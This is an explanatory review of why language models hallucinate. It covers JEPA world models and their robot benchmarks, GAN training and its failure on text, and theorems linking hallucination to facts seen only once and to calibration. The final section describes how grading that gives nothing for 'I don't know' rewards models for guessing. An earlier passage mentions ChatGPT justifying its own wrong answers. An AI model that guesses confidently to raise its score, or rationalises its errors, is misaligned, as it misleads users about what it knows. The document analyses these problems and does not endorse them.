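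LeCun also thinks a model has to learn about the physical world from video. In his September 2026 keynote at the European Conference on Computer Vision, which appears in Chinese in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he estimates that all the public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and would take one person 400,000 years to read. He also estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. At that rate, a child awake for ten hours a day takes in as much data as all that text before the age of four.

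Counting raw bytes overstates how much video offers compared with text, because one moment of video is much like the next, while text is already compressed. A model also learns different things from video. It can learn that dropped cups fall, but it needs text or speech to learn a stranger's birthday.

*LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that JEPAs can favour distracting features that persist over time, such as an unchanging background, which is easy to predict but irrelevant to the task. Encoders can also lose details that matter. When Maes and colleagues turned LeWorldModel's predicted embeddings back into pictures, the pictures preserved the layout of the scene but not always the exact angle of the robot's gripper.

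### Results on video and robots

V-JEPA 2, from Assran and colleagues at Meta, is the largest demonstration of JEPA. They trained a billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. The model receives a clip with patches missing and predicts the embeddings of those patches, with stop-gradient and a moving-average target encoder to prevent collapse. Its loss uses absolute differences instead of squared ones.

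V-JEPA 2 is particularly good at motion. On Something-Something v2, a test in which a model has to recognise what people in short clips do with objects, a probe on V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, against 69.7% for InternVideo2, the next-best type of video encoder tested the same way. In a test of predicting what someone in a kitchen would do one second later, V-JEPA 2's five best guesses included the right action 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action. PlausiVL, a system built on a language model and eight times as large, scored 27.6%. On still photographs, V-JEPA 2 scored 85.1%, below the 88.0% of SigLIP2, an encoder trained on pictures with captions. These encoders also learned from different data, so the training objective alone can't explain the differences in their scores.

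For robot control, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with records of its movements. They then tested the system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded actions. Each success rate is an average over ten trials in each laboratory.

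| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Assran and colleagues also compared predicting pixels with predicting embeddings more directly, by planning with Cosmos, a video-generation model they adapted to the same robot data. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action and never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2-AC considered ten times as many candidate actions in 16 seconds, and succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box. Cosmos was built to generate video, and its developers may not have tuned it for control. Still, the gap supports LeCun's claim that planners work better when they don't predict pixels.

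The researchers helped the system with the pick-and-place tasks by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor is itself autoregressive, so its errors accumulate in longer predictions, as Assran and colleagues acknowledge. Replanning limits this accumulation because each new camera image replaces a predicted state with an observed one.

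LeWorldModel, from March 2026, is far smaller, with 15 million parameters. It learns its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor. Its loss is just the prediction error plus SIGReg. It plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, a JEPA built on a large pretrained encoder. In simulation it did better than DINO-WM at pushing a T-shaped block into place, slightly worse at moving a cube, and worse at the simplest task, moving between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that such a simple scene has too little variety to fill the high-dimensional bell curve that SIGReg pushes the representations toward. They say its planning is still limited to short horizons.

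LeWAM, which Fu and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses part of that limit. It has about 17 million parameters and adds a policy, a component that proposes actions. The policy learns from recorded actions, and the planner starts from its proposals instead of from random ones. It then improves each proposal by gradient descent through the world model. On simulated tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, success rose from 28.6% with earlier JEPAs to 89.7%. With goals 100 steps away, it rose from LeWorldModel's 10.9% to 46.2% across four tasks. LeWAM also produced plans about 32 times as fast. (The same month, *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) introduced a different system under the same name.)

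Search may not account for most of these large gains. Without planning, LeWAM's policy already succeeded 86.7% of the time on average across four tasks. Planning added 14.7 percentage points on the block-pushing task, but when Fu and colleagues removed the policy and searched with the world model alone, the result on that task was only competitive with LeWorldModel's. Much of the improvement seems to come from learning to imitate recorded actions, a method LeCun had criticised in his keynote a month earlier for needing too much data. *WA-JEPA* (November 2026) takes a similar approach, refining a single proposed plan instead of testing hundreds. It reached 100% on the cube and two-room tasks and matched LeWorldModel's reported 96% at block-pushing.

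All of those success rates come from simulations. On physical robots, Fu and colleagues ran 30 trials of each of three tasks. LeWAM succeeded in 33.3% of them, or 35.6% with a frozen V-JEPA encoder. Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, succeeded in 38.9%. π₀.₅, a much larger model that combines vision, language and action, succeeded in 28.9%. LeWAM ran its policy directly in these trials, so they don't test planning.

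### What this would mean for false statements

In these experiments, the systems classify video, predict what happens next or move a robot. They make no factual statements, and their failures are wrong labels or dropped cups. LeCun's claims about reliability go much further than these experiments, and he has left Meta to pursue them. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving, after 12 years at the company. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), is based in Paris. It raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

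AMI says in its mission statement, reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs real world real intelligence*, that it will build systems for uses such as industrial control and healthcare, "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". The statement isn't evidence that AMI has achieved this. The papers on LeWorldModel and LeWAM don't demonstrate AMI's technology either. Balestriero co-wrote both and LeCun co-wrote the first, but the papers list universities, research institutes and Samsung as affiliations, not AMI.

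LeCun reasons that a system that checks a proposed answer against an objective before giving it should make fewer mistakes than one that just produces the next token. For a robot, the objective comes from the picture of the goal. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday comes with no such picture, and a system that already had an embedding of the right date would not need to search for it. A low energy would not show that a date was correct, because a wrong date in June can fit the question as well as the right one in autumn.

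In his conversation with LeCun, Google executive James Manyika raised the related objection that searching among embeddings requires an objective, which scientists often lack when they are exploring. LeCun replied that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, and should gather more information when reliability is low. For example, a system asked for someone's birthday would look it up if its prediction was likely to be unreliable. The closest experimental result is that LeWorldModel's prediction error jumps when an object teleports, but that error is measured after the event, so it doesn't show that the model can predict when it will be wrong.

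Discarding unpredictable detail could even make factual recall worse. The text around a person's name rarely determines their birthday, so an embedding that leaves out the date is easier for a JEPA to predict. Unless the safeguards against collapse happen to preserve the date, the system will not have it when someone asks. It could then avoid a false answer only if it recognised that the date was missing.

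A JEPA also needs another component to put its answers into words. To get V-JEPA 2 to answer questions about videos, Assran and colleagues connected its encoder to a large language model, which writes the answers one token at a time.

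## The case for a trained critic: how GANs work and why they failed at text

Unlike a JEPA, a GAN produces finished samples, such as pictures or sentences. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, because competition improves both until the fakes pass for real money. Researchers also call the discriminator a critic.

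### The game

The generator G turns a list of random numbers, z, into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. They compete over one quantity:

min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[ln D(x)] + E[ln(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first term averages over real samples and the second averages over generated ones. The discriminator raises V by rating real samples near 1 and generated samples near 0. The generator lowers V by producing samples that the discriminator rates highly.

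Training alternates between the two networks. The training program draws a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise V. Then it generates a fresh batch and adjusts the generator's weights to lower V. To do this, it works backwards from the rating to the image, calculating how a small change to each pixel would alter the rating, and then from the image to the generator's weights. The generator never receives a real image, so everything it learns about the data comes through the discriminator.

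Now suppose the generator stays fixed while the discriminator trains to perfection. Let p(x) be the probability of x in the data and q(x) its probability under the generator. At each x, the discriminator has to maximise p(x) ln D + q(x) ln(1 − D), and the solution is

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

A sample that is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output gets a rating of 0.75, and one that never occurs in the data gets 0. Putting D* back into V gives

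V = −ln 4 + 2·JSD(p, q),

where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is built from the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)], which is large when q gives a low probability to things that are common under p. If m is the average of p and q, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

This is zero only when p and q are identical, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. So against a perfect discriminator, the generator does best by matching the data exactly, at which point the discriminator can do no better than rate everything 0.5.

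### Why train a critic

In pretraining, a language model only continues human text, but in use it has to continue its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Razied illustrated it with the chess commentary. A GAN's critic rates samples that the generator made entirely by itself, so the generator is trained on the same task it performs in use.

With a critic, researchers also don't have to specify in advance what counts as a flaw. Cross-entropy penalizes an improbable token by the same rule whether it is a wrong year or an unusual synonym. A discriminator can focus on whatever distinguishes generated samples from real ones, and once the generator has fixed that flaw, the discriminator can learn to detect another. This is especially useful for images. If a coin could show either heads or tails, minimizing squared error produces a blurred average of the two, which a discriminator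 rejects because no real photograph looks like that.

Finally, a GAN can be trained using only samples, so it avoids the problem LeCun raises about video, where nobody can compute a probability for every possible frame. The disadvantage, which Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged, is that the generator provides no explicit probability for anything it produces, so there is nothing to calibrate in the usual sense.

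### Omission and falsehood

A small example shows how the two kinds of training treat errors. Suppose the data consist of two true statements, A and B, in equal numbers. Generator 1 produces only A. Generator 2 produces A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time and a false statement, C, 20% of the time.

Cross-entropy training minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q). For generator 1 this is infinite, because B appears in the data but the generator gives it zero probability. For generator 2 it is ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223. The falsehood increases the divergence only by taking probability away from A and B, so the result would be the same if the 20% went to a true statement missing from the data.

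For the GAN, the average of the data and generator 1 is 75% A and 25% B. The two KL terms are 0.144 and 0.288, and half their sum gives a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.216. Generator 2's divergence is 0.075, and lower is better, so generator 2 still wins even though it sometimes produces a falsehood. The GAN's penalty for omission is finite, however, rather than infinite as in likelihood training. The two generators would score equally only if generator 2 produced the falsehood half the time.

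A finite penalty for leaving something out matters because real models can't fit their data perfectly. If the penalty is unlimited, a model has to spread its probability widely, and some of it may go to falsehoods. Researchers have proved a trade-off of this kind between breadth and hallucination. A GAN's objective at least allows a generator to cover less of the data and make fewer errors.

### From the ideal game to mode collapse

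In practice, GANs seldom use the generator loss above. Early in training the fakes are obvious, so the discriminator rates them near 0, where ln(1 − D) is almost flat and gives the generator little signal. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator maximise ln D(G(z)) instead. This non-saturating loss has the same ideal endpoint but gives a strong signal when the discriminator easily spots the fakes.

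The substitution also changes which errors are penalised most. Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, proved that training with the substituted loss approximately minimises a different divergence, KL(½p + ½q ‖ p). In the example, this is 0.131 for generator 1 and infinite for generator 2, because generator 2 produces a statement that never occurs in the data. This reverses the ranking. The ranking stays reversed if C makes up one in a thousand of the statements in the data, when the divergence is about 0.131 for generator 1 and 0.369 for generator 2. The loss that most GANs used therefore favours a generator that omits statements found in the data over one that produces statements the data don't support.

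Generator 1 hasn't learned to detect gaps in its knowledge. It just repeats A, which isn't a remedy for hallucination. In a real GAN this failure is called mode collapse, where a "mode" is one distinct kind of sample in the data. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes complete collapse as rare and partial collapse as common, for example when many generated images show the same dog from different angles.

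The choice of divergence can't be the whole explanation. The divergence that Shannon and colleagues identified is still zero only when the generator matches the data, so a generator able to produce both A and B would score best by doing so. Goodfellow notes in his tutorial that GANs trained to approximate the forward KL divergence also end up with few modes, often fewer than their networks could produce. He blames the training procedure. In theory the generator should find its best output against a discriminator that always responds perfectly, but in practice it often behaves as if the discriminator were fixed. If D currently rates A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, the generator scores best by producing A every time. The discriminator then learns to reject A, the generator switches to B, and the cycle can repeat. In a toy experiment reproduced in the tutorial, the generator produced one cluster of points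 at a time and never settled on all of them. *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) makes the same general point, that GAN training is not the same as steadily reducing a divergence.

Eide, Solberg and Kåsen (2020), in *Sample weighting as an explanation for mode collapse in generative adversarial networks*, point to a more specific cause. The loss determines how much each generated sample influences the generator's next update. Under the original loss, a sample's weight is proportional to D, the discriminator's rating of it. Under the non-saturating loss, the weight is proportional to 1 − D. If the generator makes one kind of image too rarely, the discriminator might rate such an image 0.9. The original loss then gives it a weight of 0.9, but the non-saturating loss gives it only 0.1. Updates then depend mostly on other samples, and the rare kind can disappear as a side effect. When the researchers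 restored the original weights but kept the non-saturating loss's stronger signal, the generator covered more modes on two standard sets of small images.

A later remedy changes what the discriminator compares. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the classic loss only requires real and generated samples to be on the right sides of a boundary. If one boundary separates all the real images from all the fakes, the generator can push every fake just across it at the same point. The paper's system, R3GAN, uses a relativistic loss, which rates each fake relative to a real sample. This keeps a boundary near every real sample, so the generator can no longer succeed by crowding its fakes into one place. R3GAN also penalises steep slopes in the discriminator, on both real and generated samples, so that the discriminator stops changing the generator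 once the fakes match the data.

They tested the loss on images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. With the slope penalty on real images only, training broke down. With both penalties, the classic loss produced 693 of the combinations and the relativistic loss produced all 1,000. The network was the same each time, so it had always been capable of producing every combination, and the objective had prevented it from doing so.

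### Why text resisted

An image GAN depends on small changes. If the discriminator would score a picture higher with one pixel slightly brighter, the generator can make that pixel slightly brighter. A text generator has to pick a token, and there are no tokens in between "cat" and "dog" as there are shades between two greys. A tiny change in the generator's weights usually leaves the chosen token the same and occasionally replaces it with a different one. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the generator gets no useful gradient from the discriminator. Cross-entropy training avoids this problem because it doesn't pick a token. It only uses the model's probability for the token that a person wrote, which changes smoothly with the weights.

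Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got around the obstacle with reinforcement learning. They treated each token as a move in a game and the discriminator's rating of the finished text as the reward. The gradient is then

∇J = E[Σₜ Q(yₜ) ∇ ln G(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)],

where J is the expected reward, G(yₜ | …) is the probability the generator gave to the token it chose, and Q(yₜ) is an estimate of how well the text will turn out after that choice. Nothing in this formula requires a gradient through the choice itself.

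The discriminator can only rate complete texts, so SeqGAN estimates Q by finishing the sentence several times and averaging the ratings. Suppose the text so far is "The cat". Three completions that begin with "sleeps" get ratings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, while three that begin with "of" get 0.1, 0.2 and 0. The averages are 0.7 and 0.1, so training reinforces "sleeps" seven times as strongly whenever the generator chooses it. This works, but the signal is much poorer than in an image GAN because a low rating doesn't show which word to change or what to change it to.

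Goodfellow's tutorial lists two other options. The generator could output embeddings that a later step converts into words, or it could use the Gumbel-softmax, which replaces the choice of one token with a weighted blend. It adds random noise to the log-probability of every token, divides by a temperature and turns the results back into proportions. The output might be 90% "cat" and 10% "dog", and those proportions can change smoothly. But real text never contains a blend, so the fakes are easy to spot. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single token but also makes the gradients erratic.

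Yu and colleagues reported that SeqGAN did better than likelihood training on artificial data, Chinese poems, speeches and music. Other text GANs soon followed. Most of these papers measured only the quality of individual samples. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Language GANs Falling Short* that a model can get a perfect score on such a measure by repeating one good sentence.

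They also noticed that an ordinary language model can trade variety for quality without adversarial training. This is done by dividing the model's scores for the possible tokens by a temperature, α, before sampling. An α of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, lowering α to 0.5 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%, so the model picks unlikely tokens less often. As α approaches zero, the model writes the same text every time.

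SeqGAN introduced an artificial test in which a randomly initialised network, called the oracle, generates the "real" text. Researchers can then measure the quality of a model's output exactly, as its negative log-likelihood under the oracle. Caccia and colleagues compared the published GAN scores with those of a likelihood-trained model at three temperatures.

| Model | Score under the oracle (lower is better) |
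|---|---|
| Likelihood training, α = 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood training, α = 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood training, α = 0.001 | 4.58 |

The last model scores best by writing a single sequence over and over, so the measure means little on its own. A fair test must compare two models' quality at equal diversity. Caccia and colleagues did this by varying each model's temperature and plotting quality against diversity. Likelihood training beat the GANs trained by reinforcement learning at every level of diversity, on both the artificial data and news text. To give the GANs a good chance, the researchers built their own version with the best features of earlier ones and gave it six times as many trials to find good settings as the likelihood model got.

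TextGAN showed clear mode collapse on news sentences. BLEU-5 measures how often runs of up to five words in the output also occur in real text, and Self-BLEU-5 measures how often they recur in the model's other output. TextGAN scored 0.13 and 0.96, so it was writing nearly the same poor sentences repeatedly. LeakGAN scored 0.27 and 0.51. A likelihood-trained model at a temperature of 0.8 did better on both measures, with 0.32 and 0.41. BLEU is a crude guide to quality, since real news text scores only 0.23, but Caccia and colleagues reached the same conclusion using measures that assess whole sentences with a separate language model.

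They also tracked how adversarial training affected their own GAN, which, like SeqGAN, began with likelihood training. Variety dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial phase started. The best versions had a long likelihood phase and very small adversarial updates, so they changed least. Much of the apparent gain in quality in earlier papers may therefore have been equivalent to lowering the temperature, which requires no adversarial training.

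Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulty of training a GAN on text. This is convincing for the small recurrent networks they tested, which wrote short passages. It doesn't show that exposure bias is harmless in longer texts, and Zhang and colleagues later found that ChatGPT generated justifications for its own wrong answers. Caccia and colleagues also didn't measure whether what their models wrote was true.

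*Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), the best later attempt, makes a slightly stronger case for the critic. It used no likelihood pretraining and closed much of the gap. Compared with a likelihood-trained model, its GAN was slightly more consistent across a whole text and less consistent from word to word. Its output was still less varied by one measure. Like SeqGAN, the model was autoregressive, so LeCun's objection to writing one token at a time applies to both.

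Interest in text GANs then faded. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the early ones as unstable, prone to mode collapse and generally worse than likelihood training. Wyatt and colleagues sort the alternatives to next-token prediction into five families, and GANs are not among them, but their search only covered papers from 2020 onward, when most of this work was over. Researchers have since used discriminators to refine language models that already write well, as in the experiment by Chi and colleagues.

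### Where GANs stand in image generation

GANs remain competitive for images, where the gradient reaches every pixel. The usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated pictures. Poor quality and missing variety both raise the FID, so lower is better.

On photographs of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 in one pass through its network. A well-known diffusion model scored 4.98 and needed 200 passes. On some data, R3GAN's images were slightly less varied than those of diffusion models. On small ImageNet pictures, its recall, a measure of how much of the real variety a generator covers, was 0.59, compared with about 0.63 for many diffusion models. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues had not yet tried it on larger ImageNet pictures or on generating images from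 text.

Hyun and colleagues scaled a GAN to larger ImageNet pictures. When they simply enlarged the networks, training diverged, and the generator's early layers contributed almost nothing. They reduced the learning rate in proportion to the network's width and gave the early layers blurrier, noisier versions of the picture as their own targets. Their GAN reached an FID of 2.18 in one pass, while the best diffusion model in their comparison reached 1.35 in 250 steps. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, reached 1.94 in one pass with a 112-layer generator. They stabilised training by encouraging the generator to learn one fixed mapping from noise to images, whereas an ordinary GAN may learn any such mapping. By May 2026 a competing approach led even among one-pass generators, with an FID of 1.29 reported in *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows*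 (2026).

Discriminators are now often used to improve models that a different objective has already trained. Diffusion models produce excellent pictures but need many passes, and adversarial distillation trains a copy that needs only one or a few. *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2023) combined a discriminator with a training signal from the original diffusion model, and its four-step version outperformed SDXL, the popular image generator it started from. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) lists successors for images, video and sharpening low-resolution pictures. A discriminator can also improve quality without reducing the number of steps. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took a flow model, a close relative of diffusion models, and continued its training with a discriminator instead of squared error. The model's FID fell from 8.26 to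 3.63, or from 2.06 to 1.53 when both versions used guidance, a standard technique for improving samples. This is good evidence that a learned critic can detect flaws that a fixed loss misses.

Adversarial training is still unstable. In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025), it collapsed when applied directly to a diffusion model, so the researchers first used ordinary distillation to produce a model that generated blurry video in a single step. Li, You and Huang observe in *ROAD* (2026) that adversarial losses typically only assist another objective. Their method uses only an adversarial loss, although its generator starts as a copy of the diffusion model. It turned two large text-to-image models into single-step generators with better FID scores than the multi-step originals.

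Li and colleagues also found that a critic can learn to separate real from generated pictures only in the specific form it sees during training. Their critic used features from a frozen vision network, which were then put through a random mixing step. After training with one fixed mixing, the critic separated real from generated pictures by a wide margin, about 5 points on its own scale. With a new random mixing, the margin fell to about zero. During training with the fixed mixing, the generator's output slowly got worse while the margin stayed high. Changing the mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline.

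The critic's input also matters. One-step generators trained this way have often followed their prompts poorly. A critic that sees only the picture can't detect when a good picture shows the wrong thing. When Li and colleagues let the critic compare parts of the picture with individual words of the prompt, the match between picture and prompt improved from 0.320 to 0.331 on a standard score.

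## The case that the cause is statistical and would survive a change of design

Language models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday wrong, but DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for the researcher Adam Kalai's. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech published an explanation in September 2025. Many documents give Einstein's birthday, but a little-known person's may appear once or not at all, and no pattern lets a model work it out. The researchers argue that a model trained to match the distribution of text will fill such gaps with plausible dates. They also argue that the guessing survives post-training because of how people grade models.

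### From writing to judging

The proof links writing a valid statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. Let V be the set of plausible strings that are valid and E the set of plausible strings that are errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Kalai and colleagues assume that the distribution of the training text, p, contains no errors. The trained model has a distribution p̂, and err is the total probability it gives to strings in E.

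Any such model can also act as a judge. It accepts a string if it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The test for the judge is an even mix of valid strings, drawn as often as they occur in the text, and errors drawn at random. The share it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The main result is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the strings it accepts and their total probability in the text. Kalai and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of miscalibration.

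The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model gives that string a probability above 1/|E|. The string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The judge may also reject valid strings. Suppose these account for 30% of the text. The model must then put 30% of its probability, give or take δ, on strings the judge rejects. It gives each of them at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones can receive no more than |V|/|E| in total, and the rest must go to errors.

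If a person's birthday never appears in the text, a model with no other information about it gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold for accepting a date is 1/364, because 364 of the dates are wrong, so the model, used as a classifier, rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5, and δ is zero because the model accepts nothing. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often the model gets the date wrong.

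Cross-entropy training keeps δ small. Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to the strings it accepts, but those strings make up 80% of the text. Multiplying their probabilities by a single factor, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, could raise the 60% to 80% and would lower the loss by about 0.09. In general, δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so a model with a large δ has not finished training, provided its network can make this kind of simple adjustment.

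None of these steps depends on how the model produces a string. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis does not rely on next-word prediction or on transformers. In purely statistical terms, they say, writing one word at a time matters no more for a model than speaking one word at a time does for a person. They reject the explanation that a model makes errors because, once it has written "Adam Kalai was born on", it must supply a date. But they allow that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

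### Facts that appear once

For birthdays and similar facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a more specific bound. They assume each question has one correct answer, which is chosen independently at random and can be written only one way. They also count "I don't know" as a valid response. The bound depends on the singleton rate, sr, the share of the N training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data.

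The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are each the only one of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the number of birthdays that appear only once in the training data indicates how many never appear. A model can memorise a birthday that appears once, so the errors come from those that never appear. The true dates of these missing birthdays could be picked at random after training and it would make no difference to the model.

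With a probability of at least 99%, any algorithm that learns from N examples satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of the training facts appear once, N is 100 million and each person has 364 wrong dates, then

err ≥ 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.18 − δ.

So at least about 18% minus δ of the answers must be wrong. The 0.0146 term allows for chance in which facts the training data include. With a million examples, that term rises to 0.118 and the bound falls to about 8%. With 10,000 examples, the bound is useless. With 100 million, the bound is nearly as tight as possible, because Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm with a δ of zero that errs at most 20.1% of the time.

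The 20% is hypothetical, not measured from a real training corpus. The 18% also depends on users asking about people as often as the training text mentions them, so users who mostly ask about obscure people would see more errors. Still, the argument explains the difference between Einstein's birthday and Kalai's, which LeCun's formula does not.

Some errors do depend on the design. A trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it gives "her mind" the same probability in both cases. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on such a pair. This bound contains no δ, so miscalibration can't lower it. A network that uses the whole sentence avoids the error. Kalai and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's miscounted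 Ds in the same category. Better designs can remove errors like these, but they can't recover a birthday that was never in the data.

### What the bound leaves open

The birthday result is easier to interpret when written as err + δ ≥ 0.18. It holds for any way of learning from the examples, including GAN training, but it only sets a minimum for the sum, so a model can have fewer errors if it has a larger δ. Cross-entropy training rules that out by making δ small, but other objectives don't necessarily keep δ small.

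Suppose the earlier example, with its two true statements A and B, also has 100 false statements, and a generator produces only A, so it never makes an error. As a judge, it accepts A and rejects everything else, so its only mistake is rejecting B, which makes up a quarter of the test. A has a probability of 1 under the generator and 0.5 in the text, so δ is 0.5. The bound is then 2 × 0.25 − 2/100 − 0.5 = −0.02, which places no limit on the generator's error rate. The loss that most GANs used favours generators of this kind.

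A large δ can also come from more useful behavior. Suppose that the training text always answers questions about birthdays, and that 20% of the questions a model receives are about people absent from that text. The model replies "I don't know" to exactly those questions and answers the rest correctly. It makes no errors, but its δ is 0.2 because it gives a fifth of its probability to a reply that the text never uses. "Miscalibrated" here means that the model departs from the text, which it has to do to say "I don't know" when the text never does.

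Kalai and colleagues accept this, but they reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, which they attribute to Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli's *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), among others. Their counterexample is a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. In their view, hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have been pretrained but not post-trained.

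The title of their paper therefore overstates what the theorem proves about other designs. The information would still be missing under any design. The pressure to guess comes from cross-entropy, so it should also affect a diffusion language model such as LLaDA, which has a similar loss. A design with a different loss might not be under that pressure, though nothing in the theorem suggests it would abstain instead.

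### Validity against breadth

A separate line of work reaches a similar trade-off without assuming calibration. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) treats the truth as an unknown infinite set of strings, K, which belongs to a known and possibly infinite list of candidate sets. An algorithm receives more and more random examples from K and has to produce new strings. It is consistent if, with enough examples, everything it can produce is new and lies in K. It has breadth if it can eventually produce every string in K that it hasn't seen.

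Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that consistency alone is possible for any list of candidates that can be numbered. They used a stricter setting, in which the examples can arrive in any order. Their algorithm's output was broad but partly false at first, and it lost breadth as it became accurate. They asked whether another algorithm could be both accurate and broad. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that, for most lists of candidates, this is impossible for a large class of generators that includes next-token predictors.

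For example, suppose K is either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. After any number of examples, a number that hasn't appeared might be the missing one, or it might just not have come up yet. A generator has to include that number to have breadth but leave it out to avoid errors. One safe strategy is to name only the number after the largest seen so far. Once a number larger than the missing one has appeared, this is always right, but the generator never produces the unseen numbers below that.

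These theorems make the strong assumptions that every string is either true or false, that the examples contain no falsehoods, and that the true set is on the list. Breadth means being able to produce every remaining truth, which no user needs from a chatbot. Consistency is just as strict, because a single false string among the possible outputs counts as a failure even if the model would almost never write it. The results therefore don't predict a hallucination rate, but they do show that restricting output can in principle reduce falsehoods, and that doing so reduces coverage.

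Kalavasis and colleagues also found a way to avoid the trade-off. An algorithm that receives false strings labelled as false, as well as true ones, can achieve both consistency and breadth for any list that can be numbered. In the toy case, someone only has to point out the missing number. The researchers suggest that feedback in post-training could serve this purpose. Such feedback changes what the model learns from, and an ordinary autoregressive model can receive it too.

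### What binds a JEPA

A JEPA on its own generates no statements and assigns no probabilities to strings of text, so err and δ are undefined and neither set of theorems applies.

Once a decoder turns a JEPA's embeddings into words, the combined system has a distribution over answers, even if it always gives the answer with the lowest energy. The birthday theorem covers any algorithm that turns N examples into such a distribution, so it covers this system too, as long as the birthdays meet the theorem's assumptions. If the decoder is a language model trained with cross-entropy, like the one Assran and colleagues attached to V-JEPA 2, there is no obvious reason to expect fewer guesses about facts that neither the JEPA nor the decoder has learned.

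A system that picks the answer with the lowest energy need not have a small δ. A large δ allows a lower error rate but doesn't ensure one. For a birthday missing from the training data, some date will still have the lowest energy, and that date will be wrong 364 times in 365. If a fifth of the questions concern such birthdays, err and δ will both be about 20%.

The system would do better if it gave "I don't know" a lower energy than every date whenever it lacked the fact. Training it to predict embeddings doesn't obviously teach it to do this. A system that predicted its own reliability, as LeCun suggests future systems should, would do it, but developers could train a language model to predict its reliability too.

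### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, and the second half of the paper by Kalai and colleagues is about why it often doesn't. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can't lower a model's score and may raise it. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

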